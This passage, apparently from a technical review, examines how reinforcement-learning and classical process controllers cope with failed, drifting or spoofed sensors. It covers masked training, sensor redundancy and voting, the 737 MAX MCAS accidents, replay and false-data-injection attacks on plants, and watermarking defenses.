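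Masking during training mattered more than the network design. When the same network trained with all cameras working, it did poorly on simulated pick-and-place tasks that left the robot arm with one camera. With masked training, it kept about 70% to 80% of its normal performance across the simulated arm tasks. Masking lengthened training by 27% on average, or by 72% when the average included a simulated walking robot that was unusually slow to train.

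Several conditions limit how far these results apply to a plant. The policy knew which sensors had failed, and Peri and colleagues did not hide any joint sensor that the robot's underlying controller needed. On the heated tank, this would be like hiding the feed water thermometer but never the tank thermometer. They also assume that the remaining sensors provide enough information to choose a good action. If the tank thermometer is the only instrument that can detect scale on the coil, masked training cannot teach the policy to correct for new scale while the thermometer is out.

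*Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines masking with a memory of each sensor's recent readings so that one policy for four-legged robots can work with different sets of sensors.

### Memory in the policy

A policy with memory can fill a short gap in its readings from what it received just before. In *When Sensors Fail* (ICLR 2026), Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the same four simulated robots that Hong used for drift. They trained every policy for one million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated the training with eight random seeds.

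They count eight agents but name seven. One has no memory and acts only on the current readings. Three are recurrent networks (GRU, LRU and LinOSS). The other three use attention, which weighs past readings by how relevant they are now. These are a standard Transformer, which keeps a window of recent readings, and two variants, UniTS and Gated Transformer-XL.

At each step, a working sensor had a 1% chance of failing and a failed one had a 90% chance of recovering. The sensors also belonged to three groups, as if they shared a cable or power supply. A working group had a 55% chance of failing and a failed group a 90% chance of recovering. A sensor delivered a reading only if both it and its group were up, so it worked for this share of the time:

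0.9/(0.9 + 0.01) × 0.9/(0.9 + 0.55) = 0.61

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues set failed readings to zero and gave the policy a flag for each one. Their 60% figure, which they call a recovery rate, is evidently the share of time that a sensor works, because their formula for recovery gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

When all sensors worked, memory rarely helped, and the agent without memory often scored highest. Sensor failures lowered every agent's score. The agent without memory lost the most on average, especially on Hopper and Walker2d. The standard Transformer had the highest median score on all four robots. The recurrent networks and Gated Transformer-XL were not reliably better than the agent without memory, and UniTS did poorly throughout.

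Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute this to how the networks store the past. A recurrent network updates its internal state at every step, so a gap can corrupt all the past information it holds, while a Transformer can go back to the last good reading and skip the gap. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

The title refers to sensor drift, but the experiment contains none. No sensor reported a plausible wrong value, and a flag marked every failure. The outages were also very short. With a 90% chance of recovery at each step, an average outage lasts 1/0.9, or about 1.1 steps, and only one group outage in a thousand lasts more than three. If the heated tank's controller acted every ten seconds, its thermometer would be missing for about 11 seconds on average. An analyzer that fails for eight hours misses 32 of its 15-minute cycles, and by then a Transformer with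 a short window no longer has a good reading from it to use.

### A bound on the loss

The same paper contains a theorem that limits the average damage from missing readings:

average loss ≤ (L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ)) · Σ (1 − π_i) · h_i

The loss measures how much lower the long-run score of the policy's actions is when it chooses them from incomplete readings. The sum runs over all sensors. The table explains the symbols and gives made-up values for a tank policy that reads two thermometers, with each reading measured as its distance from normal.

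| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Weight of each step relative to the one before it | 0.99 |
| L_π | The most that the action can change when a reading changes by one unit | 2 points of valve opening per °C |
| L_Q | The most that the long-run score can change when one action changes by one unit | 0.5 per point |
| π_i | Share of the time that sensor i works (not the policy π) | 95% for the tank thermometer, 90% for the feed thermometer |
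| h_i | Average size of sensor i's reading, ignoring its sign | 0.8 °C for both |

The proof follows an error through the controller:

1. Replacing a reading with zero changes the policy's input by the size of that reading.
2. The action then changes by at most L_π times as much.
3. The long-run score changes by at most L_Q times the change in the action.
4. Sensor i is missing for a share 1 − π_i of the time, so its average contribution is (1 − π_i) · h_i.
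5. Adding up all future steps, each weighted by γ, multiplies the result by 1/(1 − γ).

For the tank, the sum is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.12. The factor in front of the sum is 0.5 × 2/0.01 = 100, so the average loss is at most 12 points. If a healthy tank scores −10 at each step, its long-run score is −1,000, and the missing readings lower it by at most about 1% on average.

The bound on the average loss does not depend on how long each outage lasts. A thermometer that is missing for one minute in ten has the same π_i, and so the same bound, as one that is missing for one month in ten. A second part of the theorem limits how far the loss can exceed its average, and this limit does depend on duration. For γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence, if the plant and its outages take more than about nine steps to become nearly independent of their starting state, the formula gives only the worst case, in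 which every action is as wrong as the assumptions allow.

The theorem also assumes that outages are independent of the plant's state, but often they are not. Solids in a sample block the analyzer, so a reading may disappear just when the product is changing, and the loss could then exceed the bound.

The first three steps of the proof also work for a wrong reading. If the tank thermometer reads 3 °C low at every step, the bound becomes 100 × 3 = 300 points, 25 times the figure for the missing readings. In both cases the theorem covers policies that act only on current readings, so it cannot explain why the Transformer did better than the other agents.

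### The worst missing input

Randomly hiding inputs during training can leave a policy dependent on a single sensor. In *ADMISSABLE*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) hid one input for an entire episode, which is more like a broken instrument in a plant than a one-step gap is. A flag marked the missing input. Every 5,000 training steps, they hid each input in turn and measured the policy's average score without it. They then hid an input more often if the policy scored low without it.

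Suppose the tank policy scores 900 without the steam flow reading, 800 without the feed thermometer and 100 without the tank thermometer. The method hides each input with a probability inversely proportional to the policy's score without it. The policy would then train without the tank thermometer in 81% of the episodes, and without each of the others in about 10%. The choice stays partly random because always hiding the most important input could make the policy forget how to operate without the others.

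Stahlhofen and colleagues compared training on the worst input to lose with uniform masking, which hides every input equally often, on three simulated robots with 11, 17 and 105 inputs. They scored each policy with its most important input missing. Training on the worst input did better on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. On Ant, the robot with 105 inputs, the policy trained with uniform masking failed badly in this test.

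Uniform masking hides each of Ant's inputs in only about 1% of the episodes, so the policy gets little practice without the few inputs that matter. Averaging the scores would also make this weakness hard to see. If a policy scored 5,000 with any one of 104 inputs hidden and zero with the 105th hidden, its average would still be 4,952.

Engineers could run the same check on a process policy before installing it. For a policy with 40 tags, they would simulate 40 runs, each with a different tag missing throughout, and report the lowest score. This would not show what happens when a failed power supply removes several tags at once.

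### Wrong readings without a flag

Engineers can train a controller to tolerate wrong readings by adding random errors to the simulated sensors, so that the policy learns from faulty values without being told which ones are faulty. Process simulators often include noise, the simplest kind of error. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes a simulated polymer reactor with noise on its readings of temperature and two concentrations. *Roll-Drop* avoids modeling the noise of each robot sensor by randomly switching off parts of the network during simulation, at a rate set by a single number.

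Training with noise does not prepare a policy for bias, because the best response to noise is averaging, which does not remove a constant error. To practice with bias, the policy needs an error that the simulator draws once per episode and holds constant. Even with this training, the policy in the satellite tests of Zhang and colleagues did badly with a constant gyroscope bias.

A policy can cancel a bias only if its other inputs reveal it. On the heated tank, a policy with memory could compare the reading with 20 + 1.2u, the temperature that the valve opening implies. If the simulator varied only the thermometer's bias, the policy would learn to rely on this formula completely. In the real tank, it would then respond to scale on the coil as if the thermometer were reading low, and leave the valve at 50% while the tank cooled. The simulator therefore has to vary the coil and the feed water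 as well as the sensor, but then the policy can no longer tell for certain which of them has changed.

Other sensors can settle the question, as in the race car of Brandt and colleagues, whose model had learned to reconstruct faulty signals.

### What distrust costs

A policy that cannot identify the faulty reading can protect itself only by responding less to every reading from that sensor, including the correct ones. With the straight-line policy, a lower gain k lets less of a thermometer bias b reach the tank but more of a change w in the feed water temperature, and training has to find the balance. Suppose the simulator draws b and w at random, with averages of zero and standard deviations σ_b and σ_w. The average squared temperature error is then smallest when

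kK = σ_w²/σ_b²

where K is again the tank's own gain of 1.2 °C per percent of valve opening. The best policy gain therefore falls as the simulated bias grows. The table uses a standard deviation of 3 °C for the feed water.

| Bias in training (standard deviation) | Best gain k | Tank error if the thermometer reads 3 °C low | Tank error if the feed water is 3 °C colder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 7.5% per °C | 2.7 °C too hot | 0.3 °C too cold |
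| 1.5 °C | 3.3% per °C | 2.4 °C too hot | 0.6 °C too cold |
| 3 °C | 0.83% per °C | 1.5 °C too hot | 1.5 °C too cold |
| 6 °C | 0.21% per °C | 0.6 °C too hot | 2.4 °C too cold |

Training with a bias of 6 °C to be safe produces a policy that hardly reacts to the thermometer. The tank then runs 2.4 °C too cold whenever the feed water cools by 3 °C, even if the thermometer is perfect. The size of the simulated error should therefore be chosen from calibration records. For example, if technicians usually find errors of about 1 °C, the first row is the right choice.

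Flagging missing readings avoids most of this loss of responsiveness, because the policy can respond fully while the flag is 1 and change its behavior only when the flag drops to 0. Engineers can get some of the same benefit for biased sensors by giving the policy a fault detector's output as a flag, but the flag will be wrong whenever the detector is.

### A policy that uses less information

There are far fewer results for process control than for robots. The closest example is *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production*, in which Simethy, Bauer and colleagues trained a policy on IndPenSim, a simulator of an industrial penicillin fermenter with a volume of up to 100,000 liters. A fixed recipe runs the first 70 hours of each 230-hour batch. The policy then acts once an hour, setting the flows of sugar, oil, water and air, the vessel pressure, and the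 set point for phenylacetic acid, a raw material. It receives nine readings, including temperature, pH, dissolved oxygen and penicillin concentration.

One training method limits how many bits of information the policy may take from its readings. To stay within the limit, the policy learns to predict its readings and to rely on the predictions when they are accurate. Earlier work on the method found that such policies cope better with noise and missing observations. In tests with limits of 1, 10 and 15 bits, the 10-bit policy produced the most penicillin, 4,961 kg per batch, compared with 4,657 kg for the 15-bit policy.

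The 10-bit policy was trained without disturbances and then tested on 26 unseen starting concentrations of phenylacetic acid. Every batch exceeded the required minimum of 2,000 kg, and the average yield was 67% higher than with a fixed recipe. A nonlinear MPC in another study achieved a 37% increase, even though it received all 35 of the simulator's measurements.

They also activated faults from the simulator, first one at a time and then all in the same batch. The yield dropped but stayed above the minimum, and the process stayed within its limits. This is encouraging because the policy had never trained with a fault. However, the minimum is low enough that a batch could lose more than half of the policy's normal yield and still pass.

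The test is also weak evidence about sensor faults. The simulator's published faults include problems with aeration, sugar feed and cooling, but only one sensor fault, a drifting pH probe. That drift hardly affected the penicillin even in batches that followed a fixed recipe. A bias in the penicillin or phenylacetic acid reading would be a harder test.

One failure occurred during ordinary operation, when the hourly policy let the broth become too viscous under an unseen starting condition and the batch ended early. The same policy finished the batch with a much higher yield when it acted every two hours. The team explains that the fermenter responds slowly, so the hourly policy acted again before its previous action had taken full effect, and that the longer interval also delayed the discharge of broth from the vessel. They advise matching the interval to the speed of the process. But a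 policy that acts less often takes longer to respond to a real change.

### How much error a finished policy tolerates

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how inaccurate a sensor can become before an existing policy needs replacing, with calibration drift as one of its motivating examples. The method applies to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), models with a finite list of states and readings and a table of how likely each reading is in each state. It finds the largest δ such that the policy's score stays acceptable even if every probability in that table is wrong by up to δ.

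Consider a simple tank controller. Each hour the tank is too cold with a probability of 20%, whatever happened before. A switch reports "cold" or "fine" and is right 95% of the time, and the policy adds steam whenever the report is "cold". Missing a cold hour costs 10 points and adding steam unnecessarily costs 2. If the switch is wrong with probability e, the average hourly cost is

0.2 · e · 10 + 0.8 · e · 2 = 3.6e

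At the design error rate, where the switch is wrong 5% of the time (e = 5%), the cost is 0.18. If a cost of 0.5 is acceptable for the plant, e can rise to 13.9%, nearly three times the design rate, so δ is 8.9 percentage points.

In a real problem, the policy's memory and the plant's dynamics make the cost far harder to calculate. Kraske and colleagues use the fact that a larger δ can never improve the worst case. Their program tries a value of δ, calculates the worst score that any table within that distance could produce, and keeps one half of the search interval depending on whether that score is acceptable.

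They solve two versions of the problem. In one, the sensor's error is fixed, as with a wrong calibration. In the other, the error can depend on everything that has happened so far. This allows more kinds of error, so δ is equal or smaller, but the second version is much easier to compute, and the method handled models with tens of thousands of states. The method works for any policy that can be written as a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them, including one written by hand.

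A process plant would first have to divide its temperatures, flows and levels into steps, and δ is hard to interpret for such readings because it measures how much probability moves from one reading to another and ignores the distance between them. If the tank's temperatures came in steps of 1 °C and the thermometer had little noise, a bias of 1 °C would move nearly every reading to the next step. The required δ would be close to 1, almost the same as for a thermometer that reads 50 °C too low. For drift in a continuous reading, engineers would learn more by simulating the policy with biases of 1, 2 and 3 °C and measuring the true temperature.

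## When does one sensor decide the action, and what does redundancy buy?

A learned controller may receive dozens of readings and still base its action almost entirely on one of them. Training gives each input whatever weight lowers the error in the training data, where the sensors are mostly healthy. Suppose engineers add a second thermometer to the heated tank and train a policy on both. In the training data, thermometer A has noise of 0.1 °C and thermometer B has noise of 0.5 °C. The most accurate weighted average gives A 96% of the weight, because the best weights are inversely proportional to the square of the noise. If A later reads 3 °C low, the average is 2.9 °C low. A thermometer's noise doesn't show how fast it will drift, so the input with the most weight may also be the least reliable over a year.

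If the two thermometers always agree in the training data, the data do not determine the weights at all. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits equally well, and the result depends on the random numbers at which training started. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because the two inputs are identical. If the weights start at 0.9 and −0.3, each rises by 0.2, and training ends with 1.1 and −0.1. The policy is then

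u = 50 + 2(80 − 1.1A + 0.1B)

The controller controls the tank perfectly while thermometers A and B agree, but an error in A has eleven times the effect of the same error in B. A penalty on large weights would have pulled both weights toward 0.5. Another training run without the penalty might have given B the larger weight.

### Measuring the dependence

Engineers can use several methods to measure how much a finished policy depends on each reading, and the methods can give different results. The table shows results from four of them for this policy, assuming the recorded tank temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C.

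| Test | Thermometer A | Thermometer B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the valve opening | −2.2% per °C | +0.2% per °C |
| Shuffle one reading among the records | Valve opening typically changes by 3.1 points | Changes by 0.3 points |
| Retrain the policy without the reading | No loss | No loss |
| Closed loop, with the thermometer reading 3 °C low | Tank 2.3 °C too hot | Tank 0.2 °C too cold |

Retraining without A does not reduce performance because B carries the same information, so this test would rank both thermometers last. That ranking is correct about how much information each one adds, but it would badly mislead an engineer who wanted to know what happens when A drifts. Shuffling works here because the policy is linear. With a neural network, shuffling would create combinations that never occurred in training, such as 82 °C from A and 78 °C from B, and the network's response to them may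 have little to do with its normal behavior.

Slopes are cheap to calculate, but they cover only one moment. Consider a policy that receives its own previous action, as the wastewater networks of Adil and Vilanova do, and every ten seconds computes

u = previous u + 0.002(80 − y)

Its slope is a thousandth of the original straight-line policy's, but the small corrections add up until the reading is 80 °C. A thermometer that reads 3 °C low therefore makes the tank 3 °C too hot, compared with 2.1 °C for the straight-line policy.

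The closed-loop test is therefore the one to trust, although it needs a simulator. Engineers would add a realistic error to one reading at a time, let the simulated plant settle, and record the true values.

### An automatic function with one sensor

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when an automatic function relies on a single sensor. The function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), followed rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage.

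According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, MCAS used only one of the two sensors on each flight. Two flight control computers alternated between flights, each using the sensor on its own side. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 was using the left computer, and the left sensor read 21° higher than the right one. The aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killed 157.

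The Lion Air sensor had a silent fault because a repair shop had miscalibrated it before mechanics installed it as a replacement. Investigators could not establish that anyone had properly carried out the installation test, which would have revealed the error. According to a review by the U.S. aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the unit that processes the signal detects electrical failures, such as a broken wire, but passes on the output of a bent or miscalibrated sensor labeled "valid".

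MCAS then acted on the false value repeatedly. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5°. When the pilots countered it with the trim switches and released them, the function reset and could activate again five seconds later. KNKT notes that two activations without correction were enough to reach the stabilizer's nose-down limit. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault. They found the solution, switching off the electric trim, after about 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations.

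The aircraft already had a second sensor, and KNKT says the designers could have considered using both. The rules did not require it, because Boeing had rated an unintended activation as a "major" failure in normal flight. That rating allowed one failure per 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating would have allowed only one per 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. From the accident, KNKT estimates that the sensor actually fails about once per million flight hours. Boeing recorded 25 stall warnings, mostly from failed sensors of this type, in more than 240 million flight hours, which implies about one failure per 10 million. KNKT's estimate is uncertain because it apparently rests on a single failure, but both estimates are within the limit for a "major" failure.

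Redundancy alone might not have saved the aircraft. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the investigation listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor. The redesign therefore changes more than the inputs. The software now compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from using their readings when they differ by more than 5.5°. It also lets MCAS activate only once per high-angle event and limits its commands so that the pilots keep enough control to recover.

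The FAA says the 5.5° limit allows for sensor tolerances and for real differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft, so a smaller bias would pass the comparison. With only two sensors, the software also cannot determine which one is wrong, so it can only stop using both. That works for MCAS because pilots can fly without it, but the controller of a reactor that needs constant cooling would still have to act on some reading.

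### Three thermometers, one drifting

With three sensors, a control system can pick the middle reading, a method called median selection. Suppose the heated tank has three thermometers. A is accurate at first and drifts upward by 0.05 °C a day, B always reads 0.2 °C high, and C always reads 0.1 °C low. A PI loop holds the median at 80 °C. The last column shows what the tank temperature would be if the loop used the average of the three readings instead.

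| Day | A | B | C | True temperature with the median | True temperature with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 °C | 80.2 °C | 79.9 °C | 80.0 °C | 80.0 °C |
| 4 | 80.0 °C | 80.0 °C | 79.7 °C | 79.8 °C | 79.9 °C |
| 20 | 80.8 °C | 80.0 °C | 79.7 °C | 79.8 °C | 79.6 °C |
| 60 | 82.8 °C | 80.0 °C | 79.7 °C | 79.8 °C | 79.0 °C |

With A alone, the tank would be at 77 °C on day 60. Using the median limits the error to 0.2 °C, because A stops being the middle value on day 4. It also makes the fault visible, because the loop no longer brings A's reading back to 80 °C. An alarm for a thermometer more than 1 °C from the median would go off after 24 days.

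Without that alarm, the median can hide the loss of a sensor. On day 60, the tank effectively has only two thermometers. If B then also started to drift upward, the median would follow B until B's reading reached A's.

For yes-or-no decisions, such as a protective trip, the equivalent is two-out-of-three voting, where the trip acts when at least two sensors report a dangerous value. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of reporting a false one, independently of the others.

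| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Letting either of two sensors trigger a trip makes a missed danger unlikely but doubles the false trips compared with a single sensor, and requiring both to agree does the reverse. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed dangers and false trips by a factor of more than 30.

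### When all three are wrong together

Most of that improvement disappears if the sensors can fail for the same reason. Suppose one in twenty of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects all three sensors. The chance that the vote misses a real danger rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would not reduce that part.

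Fouling is a shared cause of sensor error in wastewater, where the same water covers every probe with biofilm. Suppose three electrochemical oxygen probes in one tank read 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 mg/L low. With a set point of 2 mg/L, median selection holds the actual oxygen level at 3 mg/L, and the probes agree well enough that no disagreement alarm sounds. If a technician cleans only the worst probe, the median comes from one of the two fouled probes. The loop then holds the tank at 2.8 mg/L, and a disagreement alarm would flag the clean probe.

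Calibration can also introduce a shared error. Suppose a technician adjusts three analyzers with gas from a cylinder labeled 2.0% that contains 1.9%. All three then read 2.0% when the true value is 1.9%, so voting among them does not detect the error.

Plants can reduce shared causes of failure by using separate sample lines, separate gas cylinders and instruments that work on different principles, and by cleaning or calibrating the instruments on different days. Judging by Samuelsson's tests in Stockholm, the readings of an optical and an electrochemical oxygen probe would probably drift apart as the probes fouled. Separate tags in an archive can also come from the same sensor. All three high-level alarms at Buncefield used the same stuck gauge.

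### A model as the third sensor

Analytical redundancy replaces an extra instrument with a model that estimates one reading from others. If two thermometers on the heated tank show 83 and 80 °C, a calculation from the valve opening and the feed water temperature can indicate which is wrong. With the valve at 50% and feed water at 20 °C, it gives 80 °C, so the 83 °C reading is probably wrong. Plants already have most of the inputs for such estimates. The virtual sensors of Chahine and Noura work on the same principle.

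The model's estimate can also be wrong. Suppose scale has weakened the heating coil by 5%. Holding the tank at a true 80 °C now requires an opening of 52.6%, from which the model calculates 83.2 °C. The median of 80, 83 and 83.2 °C is 83 °C, which is the inaccurate thermometer's reading, so the PI loop cools the tank to 77 °C. Because scale builds up slowly, a model that nobody updates can drift much as a sensor does.

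The building controller in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* was an early attempt to combine readings and estimates ahead of a learned policy. It has three neural networks:

1. A predictor estimates the present indoor temperature from the last 20 minutes of readings and airflow settings.
2. A selector receives the reading, the estimate and the same history, and picks the value that it judges closer to the truth. It trained on pairs in which one or both values were false.
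3. The policy receives the selected temperature and chooses the airflow.

The conference version of the paper tests this design with the same random false readings but a slightly different comfort band, 20 to 24.4 °C. In a simulated building with one zone and 80% of the readings replaced, the temperature was outside the band 17.9% of the time with the policy alone and 2.5% with all three networks. In a building with four zones, the share of time outside the band fell from 22–50%, depending on the zone, to 2–9%.

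The protection used more energy. In the four-zone building at the highest fault rate, the energy cost was 23% above that of healthy operation. With healthy sensors, the framework added no overhead in the four-zone building but raised the cost by about 5% in the single-zone building, although the paper says that it adds none when there is no fault.

Random jumps of many degrees are also the easiest faults for a selector to recognize. The paper reports that passive sensor faults such as bias and drift account for more than a quarter of the faults in one common type of air-supply unit, but the experiments include neither. A slowly drifting thermometer would have the same error in the 20 minutes of history that the predictor uses, so the reading and the estimate would probably be wrong by nearly the same amount, and the selector would have no correct value to choose.

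Monroy, Paco and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Long-Term Autonomy*, simulated an irrigation controller whose soil moisture sensor drifted for nine years. One policy received only the sensor reading, and another also received an estimate from a digital twin, a computer model of the soil. The second policy's total reward was 7.2 times that of the first (the paper reports "722% higher", but the increase is 622%). For a target moisture of 0.6, its typical error was 0.22, compared with 0.48 for the first policy.

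In this test, the digital twin was the simulation itself, so the second policy received the true moisture as an input. Monroy and colleagues conclude that it learned to ignore the sensor. It therefore relies on a single input again, and an error in the model would affect the valve as easily as drift did. They chose a perfect model to isolate the effect and leave imperfect ones to future work. The drift was also extreme. At 0.001 a day, it adds up to about 3.3 over the nine years, more than five times the target, so a simple range check would have rejected the sensor long before the end.

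### Straight to the policy, or through a selector?

Having many inputs does not guarantee redundancy, as an early experiment suggests. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural policy to drive a simulated race car with 29 sensors, then searched for a short, readable program that imitated it. The program for the accelerator used only two sensors, engine speed and the car's position on the track. They blocked those two at random and measured how far each controller drove before crashing.

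| Track and share of time blocked | Neural policy | Short program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1, 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1, 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg, 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg, 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The neural policy failed almost immediately, even though the test should have favored it. It still had 27 other inputs, and Verma and colleagues had chosen these two sensors because the programs depended on them. With healthy sensors, the program was slower than the neural policy, at about 62 seconds a lap on CG-Speedway-1 compared with 54, and it steered far more smoothly, which probably gave it more room for error.

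The result is mainly of historical interest. Nothing in the paper suggests that the neural policy was trained with blocked sensors. The policy also crashed on all four new tracks with its sensors intact, while the program finished. Masked training has since made neural policies much more tolerant of missing inputs, especially when it hides the most important input most often.

The problem is different when three thermometers disagree and no flag shows which one is wrong. Suppose engineers feed all three readings directly to a policy, and training on data in which the thermometers agree gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the error in the temperature the policy effectively acts on, leaving out the small constant offsets.

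| Arrangement | A reads 3 °C high | A and B read 3 °C high |
|---|---|---|
| All three straight to the policy | 1.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Average first, then the policy | 1 °C | 2 °C |
| Median first, then the policy | 0 °C | 3 °C |

Taking the median of the three thermometers first removes a single fault completely, but it does worse than averaging when two thermometers share an error. If all three share the error, every arrangement passes on the full 3 °C.

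A neural network can represent a median, so a policy could learn to compute one if the simulator often gave one thermometer at a time a wrong value. Engineers would have to show that the policy had learned this at every temperature and valve opening, including those that training rarely covered, whereas they can check a median selector by reading a line of code. The selector also gives operators a disagreement alarm, and the PI loop that takes over from the policy can use its output.

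Selection discards information. Thermometers at the top and bottom of a tank may differ because the water is poorly mixed, and a policy that receives only the median cannot respond to that difference. A selector that drops outliers can also disturb the process. If the selector averages the three thermometers and drops A once A is 1 °C above the median, the selected temperature falls by about 0.4 °C in one step, and the policy opens the valve. The median never jumps in this way, because it switches from one thermometer to another only when their readings are equal.

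A reasonable compromise is to give the policy the median and the spread between the highest and lowest readings, and to vary both in training. The policy could then act more cautiously when the thermometers disagree. Engineers would still have to run the closed-loop test with groups of faults as well as single ones, adding the same error to every instrument that shares a sample line, cleaning schedule or calibration gas.

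## Can an attacker use the same weakness?

A controller responds the same way to a false reading whether a faulty instrument or an attacker produced it. Attackers can alter a reading at the instrument or on the network that carries it. Unlike a fault, an attacker can adapt to the plant's defenses.

### False data injection and replay

In false data injection, an attacker changes the measurement that the controller receives. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) writes the altered reading as the original plus a bias that the attacker chooses:

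y = x + a

The formula for the attack is the same as for an ordinary bias, with a in place of b, and if a grows slowly the reading looks like drift. A PI loop would mask the false reading just as it masks a natural bias. The paper's example comes from a water treatment testbed, where a falsely high level reading keeps a pump running until the tank is empty. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes chemical processes as sensitive to such attacks because their feedback control depends heavily on live data.

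In a replay attack, the controller receives a recording of earlier, normal readings:

y(t) = y₀(t − T)

where y₀ is the genuine reading and T is the age of the recording. As with a stuck thermometer, the reading no longer follows the tank, but it still contains normal noise and passes a flatline check. In a steady plant, the recording is statistically identical to the true readings, and the attacker needs no model of the process, as *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks* (2022) points out. In an abstract on CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* page, Bruno Sinopoli of Carnegie Mellon University compares the attack to intruders who play back old security video.

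Replay is easier to detect when the plant is changing. Suppose an attacker replays old readings from only the tank thermometer, and the feed water then cools from 20 to 17 °C. The loop leaves the valve near 50% because the reading still shows 80 °C. Normally the valve would have opened to 52.5%, so a detector that compares the valve position with the feed temperature would find a mismatch.

An attack differs from a fault mainly in that the attacker can choose the sensor, the moment and the size of the error. If a policy with 105 inputs depends on one of them, a random fault would hit that input about once in 105 times, but an informed attacker could choose it every time. An attacker can also wait until the plant is running at a limit, where it has no margin for error. Voting among three sensors protects less against an attack than against a fault, because it relies on the sensors rarely failing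 together, and someone with access to a shared network could alter all three.

### Stuxnet

According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an early version of the Stuxnet malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It replayed them in a loop during an attack designed to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The screens and alarm software would have shown normal operation, and the plant's control program kept running on the false values. Langner found that the later attack on rotor speed simply suspended the control program, although many accounts attribute the replay to that attack. He thinks staff could have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. It is unclear how much damage Stuxnet did.

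### What a detector's threshold leaves

A detector with a fixed threshold limits how large a hidden error can be, but it cannot reduce that limit to zero. Suppose a detector calculates the tank temperature from the valve opening and the feed water, and raises an alarm when the thermometer differs from this value by more than 1.5 °C. Without noise, a false reading could hold the tank almost 1.5 °C off target undetected. Noise lowers this limit because it would push an error of that size over the threshold about half the time.

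Lowering the threshold to 1 °C would reduce the possible harm by a third, but with noise of 0.5 °C, it would also raise false alarms from one in 370 samples to one in 22. A cumulative-sum test detects smaller constant errors, but the smallest can still go unnoticed for a long time.

A limit on the error at each step does not always limit the total error. Suppose operators calculate the contents of a storage tank from its metered inflow and outflow, and the detector tolerates an error of 2 cubic meters an hour. A false flow reading within that tolerance can put the calculated contents off by as much as 48 cubic meters after a day. An independent level gauge would stop the error from growing unnoticed.

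In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues calculate the set of states a plant could reach under a sensor attack that stays below the detection threshold. They then look for a controller that behaves the same in normal operation but is less exposed to false readings. They demonstrate the method on a model of four connected water tanks.

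The tank policy that gave its two thermometers weights of 1.1 and −0.1 shows why this can work. Equal weights would control the tank exactly as well when both thermometers work, but if an attacker made the first one read 3 °C low, equal weights would reduce the tank's error from 2.3 to 1.1 °C.

### Checking that the readings respond

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defense against replay that adds a small random signal to the controller's output. Their idea can be written as

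u = u* + s

where u* is the action that the controller would otherwise take and s is a random number that only the control system knows. Genuine readings respond to s a little later, while a recording contains the response to older random numbers. The technique is called physical watermarking.

In a simplified version for the heated tank, the controller adds or subtracts q points of valve opening at random every six minutes. A model predicts each reading as if it had added nothing, and e is the difference between the next reading and that prediction. After N steps, the control system estimates how strongly the readings respond:

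G = Σ sₙeₙ₊₁ / (N · q²)

A valve change of one point warms the tank by 0.12 °C within six minutes, so G should be close to 0.12 with a working thermometer and close to zero during a replay. The control system raises an alarm if G falls below 0.06. The table assumes noise of 0.5 °C in e and tolerated rates of about 2% each for false alarms and missed replays. It also assumes the straight-line policy with a gain of 2% per °C, acting every six minutes.

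| Added signal | Time to detect a replay | Extra variation in tank temperature (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | About 28 hours | 0.16 °C |
| ±2 points | About 7 hours | 0.32 °C |
| ±4 points | Under 2 hours | 0.64 °C |

The cost follows from the variance of the signal. Because s is independent of everything else in the loop, its effect simply adds to the average squared temperature error:

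J = J₀ + 0.0255q²

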